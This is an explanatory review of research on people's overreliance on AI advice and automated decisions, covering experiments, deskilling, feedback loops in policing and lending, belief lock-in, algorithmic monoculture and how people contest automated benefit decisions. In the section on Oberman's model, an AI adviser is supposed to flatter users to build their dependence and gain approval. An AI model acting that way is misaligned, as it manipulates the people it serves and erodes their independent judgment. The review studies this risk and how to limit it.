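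In the third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants without these incentives and feedback. When the chatbot was wrong, they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with the 64.2% that people solved with the same incentives but no chatbot. Across the chatbot's right and wrong answers, they solved 63.3%, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time no longer gave people an advantage once they had a reason to think hard.

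Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more did worse when the chatbot was wrong. People who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short reasoning test did better. No independent team seems to have published a direct replication yet.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on whether people with access to AI remain willing to admit that they don't know something. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the language model they used almost always got wrong.

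In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the second study, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. In the last study, the advice appeared unprompted, as it does in many search engines, and people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

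The researchers had predicted that rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones with money would make people decline more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three studies that tested the prediction supported it. In the third study, for example, the incentives raised the share of declined questions from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. The increases were similar, but people with AI still declined far less often. The incentives also made them ask for advice less often and answer more accurately.

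Sensible delegation may still explain these results, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot, because the advice was usually wrong. Participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had selected questions on which this model failed. Newer models often answered most of the questions correctly, though all of those tested failed on the hardest one. People who have found chatbots reliable on films can reasonably expect a correct answer, so they have little reason to say "I don't know". But the experiments do show that people give confident wrong answers where they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. This matters a great deal for a caseworker, because recognizing that she doesn't know can prompt her to ask a colleague or request another document.

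### Bainbridge's argument about practice

All of these experiments lasted a few hours at most. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is about what happens over years. In the industrial plants and aircraft she described, designers considered human operators unreliable, so they automated what they could and left the operators the rest, which was usually watching the system and taking over when it failed.

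Bainbridge thought that automation itself makes people worse at this remaining work. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. It also requires a sense of what the process has been doing, which operators get from controlling it and are slow to regain. Monitoring is also hard, because people cannot keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens. A system is most likely to fail in unusual conditions, so the operator who takes over needs more skill than she did when she ran the plant every day. Ironically, the most reliable systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

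She also pointed out that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. At the benefits office, the experienced caseworkers learned to spot a forged payslip by reading thousands of payslips. If new staff read only the cases the software has already sorted, and see the score first, it is not clear how they would learn to do this.

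Laboratory experiments have since supported part of the argument. For example, people who used a highly automated aid to supervise a simulated process had trouble going back to manual control. The auditors mentioned in the previous section are another example. A study of doctors comes closer to testing the argument directly in real work.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. As the doctor examines the bowel with a camera, the software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software was introduced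 and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, still working without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as patients' age and sex.

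This is worrying, but the study was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign centres to adopt AI or compare them with centres that carried on without it, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. One possible cause is workload, since busier doctors may look less carefully, and the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. It is also puzzling that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months before. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it might also mean that something unrelated to dependence on AI had reduced detection at these centres.

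Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of procedures to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become used to a screen that marks suspicious spots and searched less actively when it didn't. The difference matters to the hospital because a habit of attention might return after a few weeks of unaided work, while a lost skill might take much longer. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to find out which had happened. It also did not test Bainbridge's most serious worry, since all of these doctors had learned the job without AI.

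### What reduces overreliance, and at what cost

Warnings have only a modest effect. In a second cockpit experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference, and neither did telling students that they had to check every instruction. Adding a second crew member didn't help, even though both students were responsible for monitoring the instruments. Only training that explained errors of omission and commission had an effect. Students with this training followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but the training did not reduce the number of events they missed.

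Making people answerable for their decisions has produced mixed results. In a 1998 study of airline pilots in a simulator, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and a fourth colleague found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful. Some pilots also "remembered" cues that had never appeared, so people's later explanations of why they agreed with a system may be unreliable.

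The evidence for feedback is stronger. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback helped people tell good chatbots from bad ones. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, feedback and payment together doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers. People also accepted slightly more of the correct answers (92.2%, up from 87.6%), so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. A benefits office would have to create its own feedback, because most wrongful refusals never come to light. It could mix old claims with known outcomes in with the new ones and tell caseworkers how they did, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to test their screeners. Staff would then have to spend time on claims that the office has already settled.

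Another approach changes when people see the advice. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes someone think before accepting a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 participants who had to choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in a meal. In one version, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In another, they had to wait for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they requested it. Participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with designs that simply showed the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

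People also liked the most effective designs least. This puts pressure on organisations that let staff choose their tools, and on companies whose customers can go elsewhere, to remove the features that work. On average, the designs were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, such people already used the chatbot less and solved more of the puzzles on which it was wrong.

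Asking people to write down their reasons is a milder form of the same idea, but it doesn't guarantee that they think. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to justify accepting or rejecting an AI system's writing suggestions, some of which the researchers had made faulty. When students accepted a faulty suggestion, they most often gave a vague justification, such as "it's reasonable". They were better at explaining what was wrong with an invalid inference than at questioning an invented fact. A caseworker who must type a reason for each refusal could likewise satisfy the requirement by rewording the software's explanation.

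*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that people can set for themselves. A user would decide before starting whether the chatbot is to act as a tool or an adviser, make at least one independent check before a decision with real consequences, and wait before acting on the most important decisions. These rules take little effort and leave the user in control, but the paper presents no new data, and its proposal relies on people noticing when they need a rule.

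The benefits office could use a forcing function without much extra staff time if it applied it selectively. Suppose caseworkers must record their own view of a claim before they see the score, and this takes ten minutes. Doing this for all 10,000 claims would take about 1,670 hours a year, roughly one full-time post. Doing it only for the 800 claims the software recommends refusing would take about 133 hours, but caseworkers would soon realise that being asked for their view means the software has recommended refusal. To avoid this, the office would have to mix in other claims, chosen at random. Adding 800 of them would bring the total to about 267 hours, and caseworkers would also read some of the files in which errors of omission go unnoticed.

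## How reliance, data and beliefs reinforce an automated procedure

Caseworkers who record their own view before they see the software's score should catch more of its errors. But years of use can change both how many errors there are and how hard people look for them. Caseworkers may rely on the score a little more each year. The office's records may come to reflect its own past refusals. A manager who wonders whether the procedure is sound may ask a language model trained on text by people who had also consulted language models. Each of these changes can reinforce itself. When many offices use the same software, they all repeat its mistakes.

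### Reliance that grows with use

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens to people's freedom to ignore an AI's advice if following it today makes them more likely to follow it tomorrow. This freedom is why an AI that can only give advice seems safe. The paper has no data on real users.

Reliance in this model is the probability that a person does what the adviser recommends in a given round. Otherwise she does what she would have done anyway. It changes according to

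reliance next round = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance),

where δ is the share of reliance that fades each round and η is how strongly the adviser's messages build it up. Suppose a caseworker follows the score 10% of the time at first, with δ = 0.05 and η = 0.2. Her reliance rises to 0.095 + 0.18 = 0.275 in the next round and to about 0.406 in the one after. It settles at 0.8, where the gain in each round (0.2 × 0.2) equals the loss (0.05 × 0.8). Her starting point makes no difference to where she ends up. To hold her reliance at 0.5, the office would have to make it fade as fast as it builds, with δ also at 0.2.

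The equation has no term for the quality of the advice, so it cannot reproduce what happened in Jones and colleagues' experiments, where people learned from feedback to distrust a bad chatbot. It is a more plausible model of offices that seldom find out about their mistakes.

Oberman measures a person's power by the best result she can guarantee, whatever the adviser says. Suppose that in each round she can do a worthwhile task, worth 1, or an easy one, worth 0, and that on her own she would always choose the worthwhile one. At a reliance of 0.8, an adviser that always recommended the easy task would leave her with an average of 0.2 a round. Her guarantee is therefore 0.2, even if the adviser always recommends the worthwhile task and she gets 1 every time. Oberman takes this idea from Pettit's account of domination, in which a power counts whether or not anyone uses it. His proof that more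 reliance always means less power assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done on her own. This is realistic for a chatbot, which can produce almost any text.

Even a little reliance can do a lot of harm over time, because one bad step may spoil everything that follows. In one of Oberman's calculations, where the future matters for roughly ten rounds, redirecting 5% of a person's behaviour in each round could reduce the total value she gets by up to half.

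### When an adviser gains by building reliance

Oberman next supposes that the adviser's reward is the user's approval, and that people who rely on it more give the same answer a higher rating. In each round the adviser can give its most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds dependence, for example by flattering the user. The flattering answer costs *c* in approval now. For a user who starts with no reliance, it raises reliance by η, and each unit of reliance adds α to the approval in every later round. Let γ be the weight the adviser puts on the next round's approval compared with this round's. If reliance does not fade, the extra approval is worth αηγ/(1 − γ) in total, and this exceeds the cost when

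γ > *c*/(αη + *c*).

An adviser whose patience γ is below a threshold does best by always being helpful, while a more patient one does best by building reliance for a while and then stopping. If *c* and η are both 0.1 and α is 1, the threshold is 0.5. An adviser with γ = 0.45 then never builds reliance, one with γ = 0.55 builds it to 0.19 over two rounds, and one with γ = 0.99 builds it to about 0.99.

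The length of the relationship has a similar effect. Let *c* be 0.1, η 0.01 and γ 0.95. Flattering the user in the first round loses the adviser 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. After discounting, these additions total 0.097 in a session of fifteen rounds and 0.102 in a session of sixteen. The adviser's best policy is therefore to build reliance in sixteen-round sessions but not in fifteen-round ones. The practical difference is tiny, because in sixteen rounds the best policy is to flatter the user only once, which brings reliance to 0.01. In a relationship with no end, however, the adviser would continue for 64 rounds, until reliance reached about 0.47.

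Three safeguards do quite different things in the model:

- **A check before launch.** Developers could verify that no single message can change the user's behaviour by more than her current reliance allows. Every message passes this check automatically, and reliance then grows, so the check puts no useful limit on the loss.
- **A cap on reliance.** If something outside the conversation keeps reliance below a fixed level, it limits how much of her guarantee the person can lose. It does not undo harm already done. Suppose the adviser keeps steering her towards a bad situation that she can never leave, and the cap is 0.05. The chance that she has avoided it after 50 rounds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.
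- **A reset.** Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the reason to build reliance, because the adviser has no time to benefit. But a person's habits are not stored in the adviser's memory. Oberman accepts that a trusting user may begin each session with high reliance, and a reset does nothing about that.

None of the three restores skills that people have lost through disuse, a loss the model leaves out. The model also leaves out the common case where someone neither obeys the software nor ignores it, such as when a high score leads a caseworker to check the payslips more closely.

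The part about incentives applies more naturally to chatbots than to risk scores, since a score receives no approval from caseworkers. A little evidence supports its main assumption. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with the potential to disempower them, though rating a reply highly is not the same as relying on the adviser. The benefits office could still use a cap. If a random 30% of claims never received a score, the software could determine at most 70% of the decisions. The office could also show caseworkers the software's mistakes, but it would first have to find them.

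### Missing outcomes

The office usually stops looking into a claim once it refuses it, so it never learns whether the refusal was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the known outcome a program learns from. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of credit scores. A lender sees whether someone defaults only if it approved the loan and the person accepted the terms.

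The benefits office's own figures could badly mislead it. In the scenario where 420 of the software's 800 recommendations to refuse were wrong, caseworkers reversed 40 of them and 30 people won on appeal. If the office counts the remaining 730 as false claims, it will conclude that the software was right 91% of the time, when it was right about only 380 claims, or 47.5%. A new version trained on these records would learn to refuse the same kinds of people, and would score well when tested against the same records.

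A statistician might try to fill the gap with similar claims that the office paid. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything relevant. For example, if caseworkers refuse everyone with a certain work history, there are no similar paid claims. The problem is worse if caseworkers acted on things they never wrote down, such as a claimant's manner at the counter, because the paid and refused claims differ in ways that nobody can adjust for. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with this situation, where the data may support only a range of answers about whether an algorithm would do better than the people it replaces.

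Medicine has long had its own version of this problem, verification bias, because doctors tend to order definitive tests for patients they already suspect are ill. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Corbin and colleagues showed in 2023 that evaluating a model only on patients with known outcomes can give a substantially wrong estimate of its performance on the patients it is meant for.

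De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree. If experienced caseworkers nearly always refuse a certain type of claim, developers could use that agreement in place of the missing outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a method like this in simulations where outcomes were known only for the cases staff had taken up, as at a child maltreatment hotline. Combining expert judgments with the known outcomes gave the best predictions in all but one type of case. Such a method will also copy any mistake that the experts share.

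Investigating a random sample of flagged cases is safer. The benefits office can do this fairly cheaply, because a claimant was either eligible or not, and investigators can usually establish which. If they looked into 40 of the 800 flagged claims, they could expect to find about 21 wrong recommendations in the bad scenario and three or four in the good one, where only 70 of the 800 were wrong. This is harder for a lender, which can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have defaulted and so has to make some loans that it expects to lose money on. A court would have to release people it considers dangerous. Researchers who study bail have instead used the differences between judges, since lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter ones would have jailed.

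### Predictive policing

Missing outcomes are more harmful when software also decides where people look. Police forces have used programs that predict where crime will happen and send patrols there. The crimes those patrols discover then become the data for the next prediction.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a model in which one officer visits one of two areas each day. The chance that she goes to an area equals its share of the crimes recorded so far, and she can record a crime only where she is. This is a version of the urn that David used to explain path dependence, with recorded crimes in place of coloured balls. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck, and the software never detects that the rates are equal.

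Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime when she visits area A and an 11% chance when she visits area B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send her to A on about 48% of days and to B on 52%. In the model, she eventually goes to B every day, because B's slightly higher rate produces a few more records, which lead to more visits and then to more records.

The drift may take a very long time, though. By a rough calculation, if each area starts with 100 recorded crimes, B would need about 200,000 before A's share of the patrols fell to a third. The drift is quicker when crime rates differ more. It is also quicker when the software uses only recent records, because the old crimes from the neglected area drop out of the data.

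Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in parts of Oakland, California. Between the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the higher one should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol there. Giving equal weight to crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where the police are, reduced the error but did not remove it. When the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police used at the time, the split of patrols varied greatly between runs.

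Their solution is to throw away some of the data. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes that patrols discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in B. The remaining records then reflect the crime rates rather than where patrols were sent. The simple model then settled near the right split, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around it. The police still have to visit both areas now and then, because no correction can supply data from a place where nobody goes. Similarly, a benefits office that investigates the 200 claims with the highest scores must also investigate some others at random to get the data it needs for a correction.

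All of this evidence comes from models and simulations, so it does not show what happened in any real city. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and they warn that their correction might not work if that assumption is false. They also treat crime rates as fixed, although more patrols might deter crime.

### Predictions that change the outcome

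If patrols do deter crime, the prediction changes the outcome it was meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. In its main example, a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Organisations often respond to changing data by retraining the model. A model is stable if retraining it on the outcomes it helped to produce would give back the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a smaller average error, after accounting for each model's effect on the outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues use an example about a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ.

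Suppose 70% of high-risk borrowers and 30% of low-risk borrowers would default if the bank's predictions had no effect. The gap between each group and 50% is *w* = 0.2. The model predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for the high-risk group and 0.5 − θ for the low-risk group. The bank uses these predictions to set interest rates, which widen the real gap by *k*θ, where *k* = 0.2. A model with θ = 0.2 predicts that 70% of the high-risk group will default, but 74% do. The bank retrains the model with θ = 0.24, and the rate rises to 74.8%. The process settles at θ = *w*/(1 − *k*) = 0.25, where the model predicts that 75% will default and 75% do.

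An auditor who compared the stable model's predictions with the outcomes would find a perfect match, but the bank's own interest rates caused five of those 75 percentage points.

The optimal model has θ = *w*/(1 − 2*k*), or one third. It predicts that 83% of the high-risk group will default, and about 77% do. Although it overstates the risk, its average squared error is slightly smaller than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.188), because outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain. "Optimal" in this theory therefore means accurate, and high-risk borrowers are worse off under the optimal model than under the stable one.

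Retraining can also lead to the worst model available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which that model is the only stable one. In a simplified version, a model is a number θ between −1 and 1, it produces an outcome of *k*θ, and its loss is θ²/2 minus θ times the outcome. For any fixed outcome, the loss is lowest when θ equals that outcome. If *k* is 0.75, retraining therefore turns a θ of 1 into 0.75, then into about 0.56, and so on toward 0. But when the loss is calculated with the outcome the model itself produces, it is (0.5 − *k*)θ², or −0.25θ², which is lowest at 1 and −1 and highest at 0.

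That example is artificial. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, stable and optimal models lie within a limited distance of each other, though Miller and colleagues point out that the limit can be too loose to be useful. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, says that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

In medicine, a self-fulfilling prediction can lead to deaths. If doctors withhold a demanding treatment from patients who a model predicts will die soon, more of those patients may die soon, and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes this danger.

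To break this loop, an organisation has to measure its own influence on outcomes. The bank could offer lower rates to randomly chosen high-risk borrowers and see how many fewer default. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that first estimates how outcomes respond to the model and then uses that estimate to choose a model. The bank would also have to decide whether it wants accurate predictions or fewer defaults.

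### Beliefs that come back through language models

Language models learn from what people write and from which answers people prefer. If earlier models have already influenced people's opinions, some of what the next model learns comes from those earlier models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that this could lead a whole population to settle on a false belief and become very sure of it. They use "lock-in" to mean the entrenchment of beliefs, not the difficulty of changing a procedure. But entrenched beliefs could also make a procedure harder to change, because people who have come to believe that a risk score is the fair way to judge claims are unlikely to look for another way.

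In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, every person makes a new but imperfect measurement and tells the AI what she now believes. The AI pools these beliefs and announces the result, and each person combines the announcement with her own evidence. She treats the AI as an independent source, although its view already includes hers, so she counts her own evidence twice. In the next round, the AI learns from her inflated confidence.

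Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as no less trustworthy than one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges to the truth if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and that nobody's does if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 101 members and both weights at 0.05, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25. This means that roughly a quarter of the group's confidence returns each time it goes from the people to the AI and back, so new measurements soon outweigh what returns, and the group finds the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4. Confidence then returns about four times as strong after each round trip, so the errors in the first few measurements grow faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group becomes certain of something false.

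In a population of a million, weights just above 0.001 would meet the condition, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows. Whether the condition is met also depends on how the AI pools people's views. If it treats the average view of 100 people as no more certain than one person's view, then λ₁ is 1/100 and the product is λ₂. The group would then go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. The theorem shows that such a loop could entrench an error, but nobody has measured the weights that determine whether real systems are above the threshold.

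Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. It played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy of the model, playing an authority, read all the opinions and announced a summary, and the 100 then revised their views. On all four subjects, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. In a debate about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for instance, the average position rose from about 0.5 to around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 over 200 rounds. The simulated people were told how far to trust the authority and received no new facts. Real people argue with one another and read the news, so the result is weak evidence of how fast, or whether, they would converge.

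### The WildChat evidence

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with general topics at the top and specific ones at the bottom. They counted diversity as high if two concepts picked at random were usually far apart in the tree. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

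The diversity of these concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4. It rose in conversations with the cheaper GPT-3.5, although it fell there too when the researchers counted concepts of every kind. The researchers suggest people may have been learning to use the models for more purposes.

They also looked at three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on those dates would suggest that the new version had caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each time, though the other measures gave mixed results for one version. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for their language, the length of their conversations and other differences. All six results pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

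Several other explanations would fit these findings. A new model version may answer differently, and people may then ask it different things without changing their opinions. The website's users may have changed, since those who find a model unhelpful tend to leave. Users may also have moved some kinds of work between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which could lower diversity in one and raise it in the other, although Qiu and colleagues doubt that this accounts for the difference on moral and political subjects. With only three dates, an election or the start of a school term near one of them could change the trend. Four months of GPT-4 data are also missing.

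The hypothesis requires both that models influence people's beliefs and that those beliefs influence the next model. A drop in diversity after a model update could occur even if only the first were true. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. An AI company could settle much of this by keeping randomly chosen users on the old version for longer and comparing what they later write with what other users write, including when they are not using a chatbot.

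In the model, the loop breaks when trust falls far enough or when people and the AI stop counting the same evidence twice. If 100 people and the AI give each other a weight of 0.2, developers would have to cut the AI's weight on each person to 0.05 to bring the product of the two weights and the number of people down to 1. They could also train the AI more on sources that do not depend on users' opinions, such as experiments or mathematical proofs. Giving everyone a personal AI might not help, because one person and one AI can form their own loop, although in the model they would have to trust each other more than themselves.

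### When many organisations use one model

Arthur's model of increasing returns explains how most councils could end up buying the same software. Each council may then make fewer mistakes than before, but people the software misjudges could no longer get a different decision from most other councils.

Suppose eleven employers screen job applicants, and each one's method wrongly rejects 20% of good candidates. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all eleven reject the same good candidate is 0.2¹¹, or about one in 50 million. Then they all buy the same program, which wrongly rejects only 10%. Every employer's error rate has halved, but one good candidate in ten is now rejected by all eleven. Real employers share prejudices and look at the same CVs, so their mistakes are not fully independent and the true contrast would be smaller.

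*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) defines outcome homogenisation as the same people getting bad results from every decision-maker they face. This can happen even when decision-makers use different programs, if those programs learn from the same data.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that a shared algorithm can also harm employers by lowering the average quality of their decisions, even when it is more accurate than each employer's own judgment and never breaks down. When employers judge separately, one may still hire a good candidate whom another underrates, but if they share a ranking that underrates her, they all overlook her. Kleinberg and Raghavan stress that this loss of quality does not always happen, though the conditions for it hold in many standard models.

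Recent work gives less cause for concern about the overall loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much a hiring market can lose and concludes that, in markets of the kind it models, shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if employers are free to decide whether to adopt the common technology, the loss can only be modest. It also points out that a shared system can pool many different algorithms. In its simulations, such a pooled system hired best, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst.

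Pooling would also help in the example. If the employers took a majority vote of their eleven original methods, and the methods' mistakes were independent, the vote would wrongly reject only about 1.2% of good candidates. But all eleven employers would reject the same people. Average welfare could rise even if those people never found work, so these results address the concern about efficiency better than the concern about exclusion.

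Pooling also depends on the algorithms making different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on standard tests and a CV-screening task. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, guessing would produce a match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. An employer that buys a second model to check the first may therefore find that it misses many of the same mistakes.

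A benefits claimant can apply to only one office, so she may be shut out whether or not other offices use the same software. But sharing software makes a high refusal rate harder to notice. If a neighbouring council used another procedure and refused half as many similar people, somebody might ask why, whereas councils using the same software will have refusal rates that look alike, and neither will seem unusual. To keep that comparison, councils could have people decide a random sample of claims without the software, or use a system built on different data, and publish how often the results disagree.

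## What it takes to contest an automated decision

A claimant whom the benefits office wrongly refuses needs a way to get her own refusal changed, and she cannot wait for somebody to compare the office's refusal rate with a neighbouring council's. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision, or the rule behind it, and get it changed. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) urged the US government to adopt binding standards for contestability, both because it is critical to fairness and because challenges can reveal faults that affect many people.

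### A result, a rule or a whole system

Suppose a benefits office refuses a claim from Maria, who works on short cleaning contracts, because her risk score is 0.84 and the threshold is 0.8. She could challenge the result by showing that her file includes another woman's earnings. If the file is correct, she could challenge the rule, perhaps because the software treats every gap between contracts as a sign of a false claim. She could also object to the office using risk scores for benefits at all. Changing the rule would help everyone on short contracts, whereas correcting the file would help only her.

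The right way to challenge a decision depends on what went wrong. Landau and colleagues point out that the data about a person may be wrong or incomplete, that the program may not reflect the law, and that an employee may misread a recommendation. A tool that estimates probabilities also makes some mistakes when everything works as intended. If the office's scores are accurate on average, one in five people who score exactly 0.8 is eligible. An eligible person with that score may find no error in her file and nothing unreasonable in the rule, so she needs someone to look at her actual circumstances.

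In 2020, Dutch campaigners won a court case against the government's use of SyRI, software that combined records from many public bodies to select people for fraud investigations. The court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the software worked. The campaigners challenged the system as a whole and did not have to prove that it had misjudged any particular person.

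### What a challenger needs

Each kind of challenge takes different information and a different authority to decide it. For the benefits office, the requirements would look roughly like this:

| | The result in one case | The rule | The use of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | That software helped decide the claim | What the rule is and when it changed | That the office plans to buy a system |
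| Reasons | Why this claim failed | Why the office chose these factors and this threshold | Why the office prefers software to caseworkers |
| Evidence | The claimant's data and score | Error rates across many claims | Tests against other procedures |
| Forum | A tribunal that can decide the claim afresh | A court or regulator with power over the rule | A court or legislature that can stop the programme |
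| Timely remedy | Payment before she falls into debt | Correction of earlier refusals as well as later ones | Suspension, with another way to decide claims |
| Route to a changed rule | A record of why she won | Someone who must review the rule when similar wins accumulate | Agreed grounds for abandoning the system |

People who don't get proper notice of an automated decision can miss their chance to contest it, as happened in Michigan. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud, and it often posted its questions in online accounts they had stopped using. Many missed the deadline to reply and found out only when the state started taking their money. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement, and 93% were wrong.

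To contest a decision, a person needs reasons specific enough to answer. If Maria is told only that her risk score was too high, she has nothing to respond to. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on building systems that people can challenge. It describes Sarra's argument that contesting a decision means engaging with its substance, which requires an explanation of how the organisation reached it, a justification of why, and an exchange with someone who can respond.

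Evidence about the rule behind a decision is usually harder to get than evidence about one case. In 2016 Arkansas began using a formula to set disabled people's hours of home care, and some lost a large part of their care. Their lawyers sued and had the software examined, which showed that it mishandled conditions such as cerebral palsy. A patient could hardly have discovered this from the letter about her own care. In 2018 a state judge barred the formula because the agency had not given the public proper notice of it.

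Whoever hears an appeal must also be able to overturn the system's decision. If an appeals officer may check only that the software had the right inputs and applied the right threshold, he will uphold a refusal of benefits even when the applicant's bank statements prove she is eligible. The applicant also needs an answer soon. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because people without other income cannot support themselves while they wait.

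Robodebt had no process for changing the rule when appeals succeeded, so the department kept raising debts by the same method even after recipients won at the tribunal. Landau and colleagues want agencies to monitor the number and subject of the challenges they receive, since a high rate may mean that a system needs redesigning or scrapping. A low rate is harder to interpret, because many people cannot afford a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and an appeal can take time away from work or from caring for someone.

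### Recourse within an unchanged rule

Computer scientists have put much of their effort into a different kind of help. Algorithmic recourse is advice to a rejected person on what to change to get another result. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treat finding this advice as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the person's recorded characteristics and *f* the decision rule. The software looks for the change *a* that costs her least and satisfies

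*f*(*x* + *a*) = approve,

and it considers only changes she can make. She can repay a debt, for instance, but she cannot become younger.

Suppose a lender multiplies an applicant's income in thousands by 2, subtracts 3 times her debt in thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant who earns 30,000 and owes 10,000 scores 60 − 30 = 30. She could reach 40 by earning 5,000 more or by repaying about 3,300. If earning an extra thousand is harder for her than repaying one, the software will recommend repaying. The lender can give her this useful advice without publishing the formula.

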